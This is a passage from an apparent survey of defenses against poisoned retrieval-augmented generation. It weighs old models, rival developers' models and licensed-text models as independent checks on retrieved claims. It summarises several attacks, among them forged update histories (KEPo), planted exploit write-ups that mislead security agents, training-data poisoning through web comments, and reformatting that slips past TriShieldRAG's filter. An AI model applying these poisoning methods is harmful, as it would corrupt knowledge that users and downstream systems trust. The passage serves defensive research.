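Strictly dated models have been much less capable than ordinary ones. In a standard test of following instructions, an automatic judge preferred the 1999 version of ChronoGPT to a slightly larger Qwen model in 12.6% of comparisons, and the 2024 version in 16.8%. Equal models would score 50%. Since even the 2024 version did badly, old knowledge can't be the main cause. The Qwen model was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many as ChronoGPT. ChronoGPT also makes mistakes about its own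 period. Every version from 2015 onward named George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2009. A defender who checked a correct document about Barack Obama against one of these versions would find a false contradiction.

Talkie 1930 is a larger date-limited model, with 13 billion parameters, trained only on historical text from a much earlier period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions drawn from writing of 1831–1930. Talkie had the best overall score when open models were compared by the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers, ahead of a general model with 72 billion parameters. But historical models could not compete with commercial ones when they had to write their own answers, and training Talkie to follow instructions reduced its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions from 44% to 25%. The benchmark partly tests period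 style, so it is only indirect evidence about fact-checking. Still, it suggests that a defender should compare the probabilities an old model gives to the document's answer and to a rival answer, as Churina and colleagues did, instead of asking the model for an explanation.

### Subjects that are newer than the model

An old model has no information about events after its training, so its coverage (the share of claims on which it can give any answer) is lowest for news, where people most need retrieval.

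In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied this problem in AI agents that use retrieved write-ups to look for security holes in software. They wrote articles that looked like ordinary write-ups but contained a false technical claim, for example that a built-in safeguard blocks a particular attack. Each article took 30 to 60 minutes to write. They counted an article as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that article.

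Park and colleagues tested the articles on 11 puzzles from hacking competitions and 11 real vulnerabilities. Some false claims failed even when the agent had to read them, while others succeeded with every model. To explain the difference, they proposed the Verification Boundary, which sorts claims by the evidence an agent could use to refute them.

| Level | Evidence that could refute the claim | Adoption |
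|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Source code or settings that the agent can inspect | Near zero |
| Knowledge-verifiable | The model's parametric knowledge | Varies between models |
| Runtime-dependent | Facts about other software or running conditions, which the agent can't see and the model doesn't reliably know | Near universal |

The pattern was similar across developers. In puzzles with a false write-up and no correct one, Claude adopted the false claim in all five cases tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may reject more, but even a better model can't use evidence that is missing from both its training data and its context.

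Eight of the real vulnerabilities became public after Opus 4.6's training data ended, so for these it was a model trained before the claim appeared. It adopted the false claim in seven of the eight cases, but rejected all three false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities, such as the 2021 Log4Shell flaw. The seven failures don't independently confirm the Verification Boundary, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by whether the agent adopted the claim, but they do show how little the model could contribute on new subjects. Without the planted article, it would presumably have given no answer instead of a wrong one, which wouldn't have revealed that the article was false either.

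The eighth case concerned Redis, a widely used database. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim because it conflicted with what the model had learned about how Redis isolates scripts written in Lua. An old model can therefore sometimes contradict a claim about something new, if the claim conflicts with how the surrounding system has long worked. However, an earlier generation of the model had adopted the same claim, so a defender who went back to that generation for more independence would have lost the only success.

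Park and colleagues also told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't. In five puzzles with runtime-dependent claims, this reduced adoption from 100% to zero or nearly zero, because the agent could use the puzzle's source code instead. Retrieving several sources also helped when correct documents existed. Neither measure lets the agent find the truth when the planted article is the only evidence.

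Information missing from an older model can still be evidence against a document if the model would be expected to have it. For example, a 2026 paper might call a disease common and well known since the 1990s when a large medical model from 2023 has no trace of it.

### Real updates also contradict an old model

When a subject covered in a model's training data has since changed, the model confidently contradicts a correct document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which an official position had been reversed or replaced: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* decision, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies. A model whose training data ended in 2023 would contradict an accurate article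 about the current law.

All 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested did almost perfectly on medical reversals from long before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 64% for a small Llama model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions were different and may have been harder, so recency may not explain the whole drop. Still, if the small Qwen model had been used to check correct documents about these recent reversals, it would have failed to confirm 39% of them.

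The study also shows the risk of putting an old model's answer among the retrieved documents, as TrustRAG does with the text its own model recalls, because such an answer is in effect an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues gave models one outdated document on questions that they had answered correctly without help. With a neutral heading and no instruction to follow it, the document overturned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. An outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

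Adding dates does not solve this. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, from before the reversal to after it. Dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a similar-sized Llama model did so in at least 47. However, a defender usually doesn't know whether or when an old answer stopped applying, and an attacker can invent a date.

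### How much a contradiction is worth

Recent changes reduce the value of a contradiction, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Take the earlier illustration of a check with no overlap, which agrees with 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and contradicts 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Suppose that a share u of the true claims on a subject report changes since the model's training, and that the model responds to these as it does to false claims. Then

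LR(contradict) = (0.05(1 − u) + 0.8u) / 0.8,

and the ratio for agreement follows in the same way.

| Share of true claims that report recent changes (u) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Likelihood ratio of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 1/6.4 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 1/2.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1/1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an older model was trained on some of the attacker's text, the main effect is that its agreement with a claim becomes weaker evidence that the claim is true. Recent changes mainly affect contradictions, because the model may contradict a true claim that reports something newer than its training data. If only a tenth of true claims report such changes, a contradiction is less than half as strong as evidence that a claim is false. The number of false alarms also depends on how common false claims are in the library.

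### Forged updates

An attacker can present a false claim as a change, even on a subject that rarely changes. The claim should then be compared with true reports of change, for which u is 1, so the old model's contradiction carries no information. The old model would reject a genuine announcement that OpenAI has a new chief executive as well as a forged one.

Zhang and colleagues' single-document attack already calls the correct answer outdated. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole history around the false claim to attack graph-based RAG, which converts documents into a network of entities and relations and then retrieves parts of that network. An isolated false statement has few connections to the rest of the network, so the system is less likely to retrieve it.

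The attacker first asks the system the target question and takes a true fact and its date from the answer. A language model then writes a false event dated to the day of the attack and a plausible series of developments connecting the true fact to it. The model also invents an earlier situation that led to the true fact, and adds sources and background. In the running example, the text would correctly name Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI, describe an invented boardroom dispute and end with Tim Cook's appointment.

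Chen and colleagues explain the effect in terms of conditional perplexity, which measures how improbable a new text Y is given an existing text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|),

where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A bare statement that Cook runs OpenAI is improbable after text that names Altman. If the intermediate steps come first, each sentence is a fairly natural continuation of the last, so the average falls.

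Averaged over three datasets, this attack succeeded 72% of the time against the local search mode of Microsoft's GraphRAG, compared with 40% for the original PoisonedRAG design and 54% for Zhang and colleagues' attack. Against an ordinary RAG system, all three succeeded about 80% of the time, so the invented history gave no measurable advantage there. Chen and colleagues also tried three standard defenses: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in documents, and scanning for suspicious text. None reduced the success rate by as much as one percentage point, which is unsurprising because the planted text contains no commands and doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question. Chen and colleagues did not test a defense that uses what a model learned in training.

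An old model can check part of the invented history, because the situation described before the true fact would have existed before the model's training ended. The defender can therefore separate the document's claims by date and ask the model only about the early ones. An attacker could avoid this check by leaving out the earlier situation, but doing so reduced the attack's success from 63% to 45% in one graph-based system. The attacker could also choose early details too obscure for any model to know, and the check would then give no answer.

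### What an old model costs

Storing an old model requires little disk space. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion takes up 140. Running it requires more resources, because the defender has to keep suitable hardware available and make at least one extra model call for every claim.

Access is a bigger problem. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it, but it may be withdrawn before others download it. He and colleagues could not complete a comparison with another series of date-limited financial models because its creators had removed it from the model library Hugging Face. The developer of a commercial model available only as an online service decides when to retire it, and can also connect it to web search, which would let the model read the attacker's page directly.

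An attacker who plans years ahead may plant a claim before an older model's training data ends. For such a model, the overlap b is roughly the probability that the campaign began before the model's newest training text was written, multiplied by the probability that the model then learned and kept the claim. If one campaign in five began early enough and the model kept three planted claims in ten, b would be 0.06, which would reduce the likelihood ratio of agreement in the earlier illustration from 16 to 7.5. Using an even older model lowers the first probability, but it also lowers coverage and makes the model contradict more real updates.

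Planting a claim early is hardest when the claim concerns a product or event that nobody could have foreseen. It is easier with lasting subjects, such as the safety of a chemical or the history of a border dispute, and an old model has the most information about these. A defender with checkpoints from several years can look for when the models' answer changed, although a real change in the facts would produce the same pattern. The defender also needs to have saved each model before the claims it will be used to check appeared.

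## Models from other developers

An old model can't have learned a claim that appeared after its training, but its answers tend to contradict real changes since then. A current model from another developer has training data that covers most of those changes but may also include the attacker's text. To use the current model as a check, the defender asks it the question without the retrieved documents and compares its answer with the claim. The documents are left out because a model given the planted text no longer produces an independent answer.

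The value of this check depends on how different the two developers' models really are. Engineers faced much the same problem in the 1980s with programs written by separate teams.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand inputs, two given versions fail together once in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and the railway signals around Gothenburg used pairs of separately written programs.

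Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Critics cited this experiment against Wheeler's compiler test. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

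Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence predicts the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case:

P(none fail) = Π (1 − pᵢ)

P(exactly one fails) = Σ pᵢ Π (1 − pⱼ), where j runs over all the other programs

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

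With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

A shared education doesn't explain the result, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results once a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees. The students had been told not to discuss the work, so they probably made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

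Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found the same pattern. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 cases with two or more failures, but there were 429. The most common fault was a shortcut that agents from several companies took in all three languages, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, and in 87 of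 those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently on the inputs for which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Likewise, comparing models from different developers should catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share.

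### The effective number of votes

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Record each judge's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that this number has variance v for every judge, and that the average correlation between two judges is φ. The correlation is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. The average error of k judges then has variance

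(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n fully independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main task, a model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. Over 1,000 items the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. The table shows the formula's results for other panel sizes at the same correlation.

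| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

As the panel grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar models would add up to three independent ones. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes on two other sets of sentences, and to 1.99 on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

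The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the main items. In a simulation of judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on the main items, and on the other two sets of sentences the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But the average judge scored 67.5% on the main items, so a defender who doesn't know which model is best still gains some accuracy from a vote.

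When all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. The panel was unanimous in 40% of its correct majority verdicts (290 of 720) and 10% of its wrong ones (29 of 280), so a unanimous vote multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by only about four.

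Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make models disagree with the human majority on the same items. But this explains little of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Using models from more developers didn't help much either. A panel of the best model from each developer was worth 1.93 votes. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of votes to 1.94.

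### The same wrong answers

When two models are both wrong, it matters to a defender whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
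| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting. They rarely are, so even models trained on entirely separate text would probably choose the same wrong answers at rates above those figures. The gap therefore shows that models make the same mistakes, but not necessarily because they learned from the same sources.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size. They suggest that newer models may be converging. Another possible reason is that good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Either way, a defender who replaces both models with better ones shouldn't expect their errors to become less alike.

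A defender who checks one developer's model against another's may in effect be asking the same model twice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no public statement connecting the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a defender's situation because it tested models on a narrow subject without internet access or tools. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the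 vote which model that was.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who couldn't test them first. Some of the hardest questions concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained or a document missing from the prompt. Voting doesn't supply the missing information when none of the models has seen the relevant text.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit on what any such panel can achieve. They model each answer as the result of a difficulty that all the models share and a random part that is the model's own. If every model is right with probability α and the correlation between these hidden scores is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large panel is

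Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the panel is still wrong 3.5% of the time, however many models it has. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, it can fail. On one medical question, a panel of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% gave the wrong answer, while a panel from several developers with an average of 72% gave the right one.

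### Honest errors and planted claims

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes on questions for which nobody had planted false answers, so they set neither a lower nor an upper limit on the second model's overlap b.

Two models may make many of the same mistakes because the same questions are hard for both, which doesn't mean that both developers collected a particular false comment about a particular product. Models with unrelated mistakes may still both have trained on the attacker's page. One piece of bad text can reach more than one developer even by accident, as when the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in models from two companies.

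The benchmarks are more useful for estimating e, the probability that a check the attacker hasn't touched agrees with a false claim by mistake. As with an older model, an attacker can choose a false claim that the second model already makes. The Colombian result suggests that e could be high for errors that are easy to make in a specialist field. It should be close to zero for an arbitrary false claim, such as a made-up revenue figure for a small company.

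More ordinary testing would not show how large b is, because a planted claim rarely comes up in such tests and the defender doesn't know what it says. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argued that when software failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently. One way to measure b would be to publish a harmless made-up claim, wait for several developers to train new models, and ask each model about it with web search switched off. The invented disease bixonimania would suit such a test. Until someone runs one, a defender has to estimate b from what developers have disclosed about their data.

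### One crawl, several developers

Much of the text in open training collections comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI uses for its OLMo models, and all the documents in two other widely used collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Commercial developers mostly don't publish their sources. They may run their own crawlers, but those crawlers visit the same public web.

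Graf and colleagues' estimate that 0.13% of attempted web comments reach training data is the product of three stages:

1. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment system.
2. When the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text.
3. Of those, 5.5% survived Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left.

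The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This is a rough estimate because the researchers did not post on live websites, some of which would have blocked automated comments, and tested only one developer's filters. An attacker could do better by running publicly released filters on a comment before posting it.

Suppose a second developer uses the same crawl but its filters pass only half as much, so its overall rate is 0.067%. To get a claim past both developers, an attacker needs enough comments in each collection. These can be different comments, so the attacker doesn't have to multiply the two rates. The table uses a target of 250 documents, which was enough for a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. The number needed for a false belief is unknown, but the ratios between the rows don't depend on it.

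| Attacker's goal | Chance per attempt | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 comments in the first collection | 0.13% | 186,000 |
| At least 250 in each collection | 0.067% | 372,000 |
| The same 250 in both, if all three stages were independent | 0.00009% | 277 million |

The second developer therefore doubles the attacker's work. It would multiply the work many times over, as in the last row, only if the developers' crawls were unrelated and the attacker had to get each comment past both developers.

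Processing the text differently may not keep the claim out either. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the strange strings that trigger backdoors but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A filter that removed all comments would stop claims planted there, but not those in false articles or wiki edits.

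Developers may differ more in what their models retain. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the format of planted text affected how much of its effect survived instruction tuning. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, text written as labeled questions and answers still had a slight effect after tuning, while the same kind of text without labels had none. Models from two developers with different tuning methods might therefore retain different claims. It is unknown whether they do. A claim about an obscure subject might survive in both models because there is little true text to compete with it.

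If a campaign is large enough to reach every developer that uses the crawl, b is roughly the probability that the second model learned and kept the claim. In the earlier example of a check that agrees with 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 when b is 0.3. When b is 0.7, the ratio falls to 1.1, so agreement provides almost no evidence that the claim is true.

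### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Models can also come to resemble each other after pretraining. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half included a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of published novels.

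Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source in OLMo 3's public training data. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text. They were more common in the stories used for later training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share was 3.0% in the example conversations, 8.0% in the preference data (pairs of answers marked as better and worse) and 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). Hamilton and Mimno suspect that all four developers used some of the same preference data, but they can't confirm this because the other three developers' data is not public. They also don't know why so few stories had such a large effect, although they speculate that developers steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories.

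Other studies of invented names suggest that models differ by developer. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes a distinct set of recurring characters for each model family. Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of cases, while GPT tended to use Elara Voss and Claude used a fixed pair. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that some models repeat the same names across languages, while other frequent names appear in only one language. The models in Hamilton and Mimno's study also used the common words at different rates. Developers may therefore share some later training data and still produce models with different patterns of names and words.

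Names in stories are a matter of style, so their spread doesn't show that a false fact would spread the same way. But a few thousand example conversations in a shared public collection could influence several companies' models, even if each company gathered its pretraining text separately. An attacker might find it easier to get text into such a small collection than into a large share of the web. A defender could reduce this risk by using base models, which have had no training after pretraining, but few commercial developers offer them.

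Text written by one model can also reach others through the web. *The Ghost Couple* describes a Spanish-language website about volcanoes that now introduces its expert as Dr. Marcus Chen, one of the names that models repeatedly invent, and credits him with studying eleven eruptions. Any developer's next crawl can collect that page, and a retriever can fetch it.

The most direct overlap, and the easiest to avoid, occurs when one developer builds its model from another's. For example, one of the 15 models in the Colombian study was Llama 3.3 Nemotron, which NVIDIA built from Meta's Llama 3.3. Any false claim in Meta's pretraining data could have reached both models. Before using a second developer's model as a check, a defender should find out whether that developer trained it from scratch.

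### Models trained on openly licensed text

A model trained on a different body of text would be a more independent check than another model trained on the open web. A few such models exist, although their developers made them mainly to avoid copyright disputes. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and old books. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion.

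According to its Hugging Face page, *Comma v0.1-2T*, which was trained on two trillion tokens of licensed text, performs about as well as models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, it scored 49.8%, compared with 45.8% for Llama 2 and 48.5% for DeepSeekLLM. Using licensed text therefore did not hurt performance at this scale, but all of these models are weak by current standards. Comma is also a base model, so a defender would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to different answers, as with Talkie.

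*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller relative, TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It is meant to help a larger model avoid reproducing copyrighted text. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text that developers could use to train a similar model.

An open license doesn't keep out an attacker, because a text that anyone may copy can still be false. The Common Pile includes wikis, StackExchange questions and answers, GitHub comments, YouTube transcripts and some pages from Common Crawl. However, Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed, so a comment on an ordinary news site would probably not have got in, though an edit to a wiki could have.

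Some other collections are harder for outsiders to add text to. KL3M, for example, consists almost entirely of government documents. But in a controlled comparison, models trained on the Common Pile performed substantially better than models trained on KL3M and two other openly licensed collections. This suggests a trade-off between knowledge and protection from poisoning, since the forums and wikis that an attacker can edit also cover subjects that governments don't write about.

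Comma's early data cutoff is another advantage, separate from its licensing. Kandpal and colleagues collected its training text in late 2024, so a claim that first appeared in 2026 can't be in it. For such a claim, Comma is both an old model and a separately trained one, with an overlap of zero but no information about recent events.

No one appears to have published a test of a licensed-text model as a check on retrieved claims. Hypothetical numbers can illustrate what such a test should look for. Suppose a leading model from another developer agrees with 90% of true claims and 3% of false ones when untouched, contradicts 3% of true claims and 85% of false ones, and has an overlap of 0.4. Suppose also that a small licensed-text model agrees with 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones, contradicts 25% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and has an overlap of 0.05.

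| Check | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Likelihood ratio of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another developer | 2.2 | 1/17 |
| Small licensed-text model | 2.6 | 1/1.9 |

The weak model's agreement is slightly better evidence than the leading model's, because the attacker rarely reaches the weak model. But the leading model's contradictions are strong evidence despite the large overlap, while the weak model's are very weak evidence because it contradicts many true claims. A defender who has to choose one would therefore do better with the leading model, as long as the system relies on its contradictions and gives its agreement little weight.

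### Costs and false alarms

Consulting another developer's model costs little. Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 to generate 20,000 stories averaging 640 words, or less than a cent per story. They used small models, and larger ones cost more, but a factual check needs only a short answer. However, the defender has to send the question to another company, which may rule out this check for confidential material.

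Adding more models soon stops being worthwhile. At the correlation in Kohli's study, going from one judge to five adds 0.95 effective votes, and going from five to nine adds only 0.23. These figures measure protection against unintentional errors. Against an attacker, a sixth model trained on the same crawl may add even less, while one trained on separate text could add more than its accuracy would lead us to expect.

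A larger panel can also raise more false alarms, depending on how the defender uses it. In the Colombian study, all 15 models answered correctly on only 95 of the 305 questions. A defender who accepted a document only when every model agreed with it would have rejected the correct answer to 69% of the questions. With a majority vote, the defender would have rejected about 16%. Using only the best model would have reduced this to under 10%, but the defender would have needed questions with known answers to identify that model.

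## Why a panel must not read the suspect documents

A second developer's model is a check on a retrieved document only if it answers without reading that document. Defenders may be tempted to give the same retrieved documents to models from several developers and accept the majority answer, because the system has already fetched the documents and models can answer more questions with them.

The models on such a panel were trained somewhat independently, because different companies built them, but they all read the same evidence. A model that answers from memory is a separate source. If it is given the retrieved documents, it becomes largely another reader of them.

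A model that reads the suspect documents can still add something by rejecting what they say, but models often fail to. For *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), researchers took questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered correctly from memory and asked them again with misleading documents. GPT-4o gave up its correct answer in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports larger differences among five models in 15 attack scenarios. The attack worked on Llama 4 in 14 scenarios and on GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, in seven.

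The overlap b combines both routes to the checking model. Suppose that reading the documents misleads it with probability r, and that its training taught it the planted claim with probability s. If the two are unrelated,

b = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s).

The table uses r = 0.57, from the first experiment, and an illustrative s = 0.3. As before, the untouched check agrees with 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

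| Checking model | Overlap (b) | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents, partly exposed training | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| Reads the documents, clean training | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Answers from memory, partly exposed training | 0.30 | 2.4 |

A model that was trained on perfectly clean data but reads the documents is therefore a worse check than a partly exposed model that doesn't read them. Even if reading the documents made the clean model agree with every true claim, its ratio would rise only to 1.7.

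### Three models, one set of documents

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a defense around such a panel and then attacked it themselves. It has three stages:

1. When a document enters the library, the system scores it for repetitive wording and for features of known attacks, and blocks it if the score is too high.
2. After retrieval, the system gives each document a trust score based on its source label, how many words it shares with the other retrieved documents, and its similarity to the question. It discards documents with low scores.
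3. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 all read the remaining documents and answer the question. If at least two agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

Mohanty and colleagues chose the three models so that their training was as independent as possible. They tested the system on 100 questions from each benchmark, using five malicious texts per question from the set that Zou and colleagues released for PoisonedRAG. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

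| Attack | Benchmark | No defense | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Natural Questions | 79 | 1 |
| Original | HotpotQA | 89 | 10 |
| Adapted | Natural Questions | 56 | 62 |
| Adapted | HotpotQA | 86 | 85 |

The fall from 79% to 1% is almost no evidence about the panel, because the first stage blocked planted texts on 99 of the 100 questions and the three models rarely saw one. The researchers based the adapted attack on an attacker who knew how the first stage worked. They changed only the formatting of the documents and kept the false passages. All 500 documents then passed the first stage, and the other two stages provided no measurable protection on either benchmark.

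The second stage failed because it rewards documents for resembling each other. Texts written to support one false claim share more vocabulary than honest articles by different people. Mohanty and colleagues expected planted documents to outscore honest ones only when they made up more than half of the retrieved set. This happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. The stage failed even though the source labels in the experiment identified the planted documents as poisoned. A real attacker would avoid such labels.

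It is less clear why the defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues blame the third stage for throwing out honest documents before the second vote. But in a separate test where they set the number of planted documents directly, this never happened when three or more of the five were planted. The weaker panel members may partly explain the result. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

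That separate test also shows what the panel's agreement is worth. Agreement here is the average share of the vote behind the winning answer.

| Planted documents out of five | Attack success | Panel agreement | Questions on which the third stage discarded an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
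| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models usually agree when none or all five of the documents are planted, because the documents are then consistent with each other. When only some are planted, the models split over which account to believe. When all five are planted, the models agree on the planted account, so the second vote, which depends on disagreement, rarely takes place.

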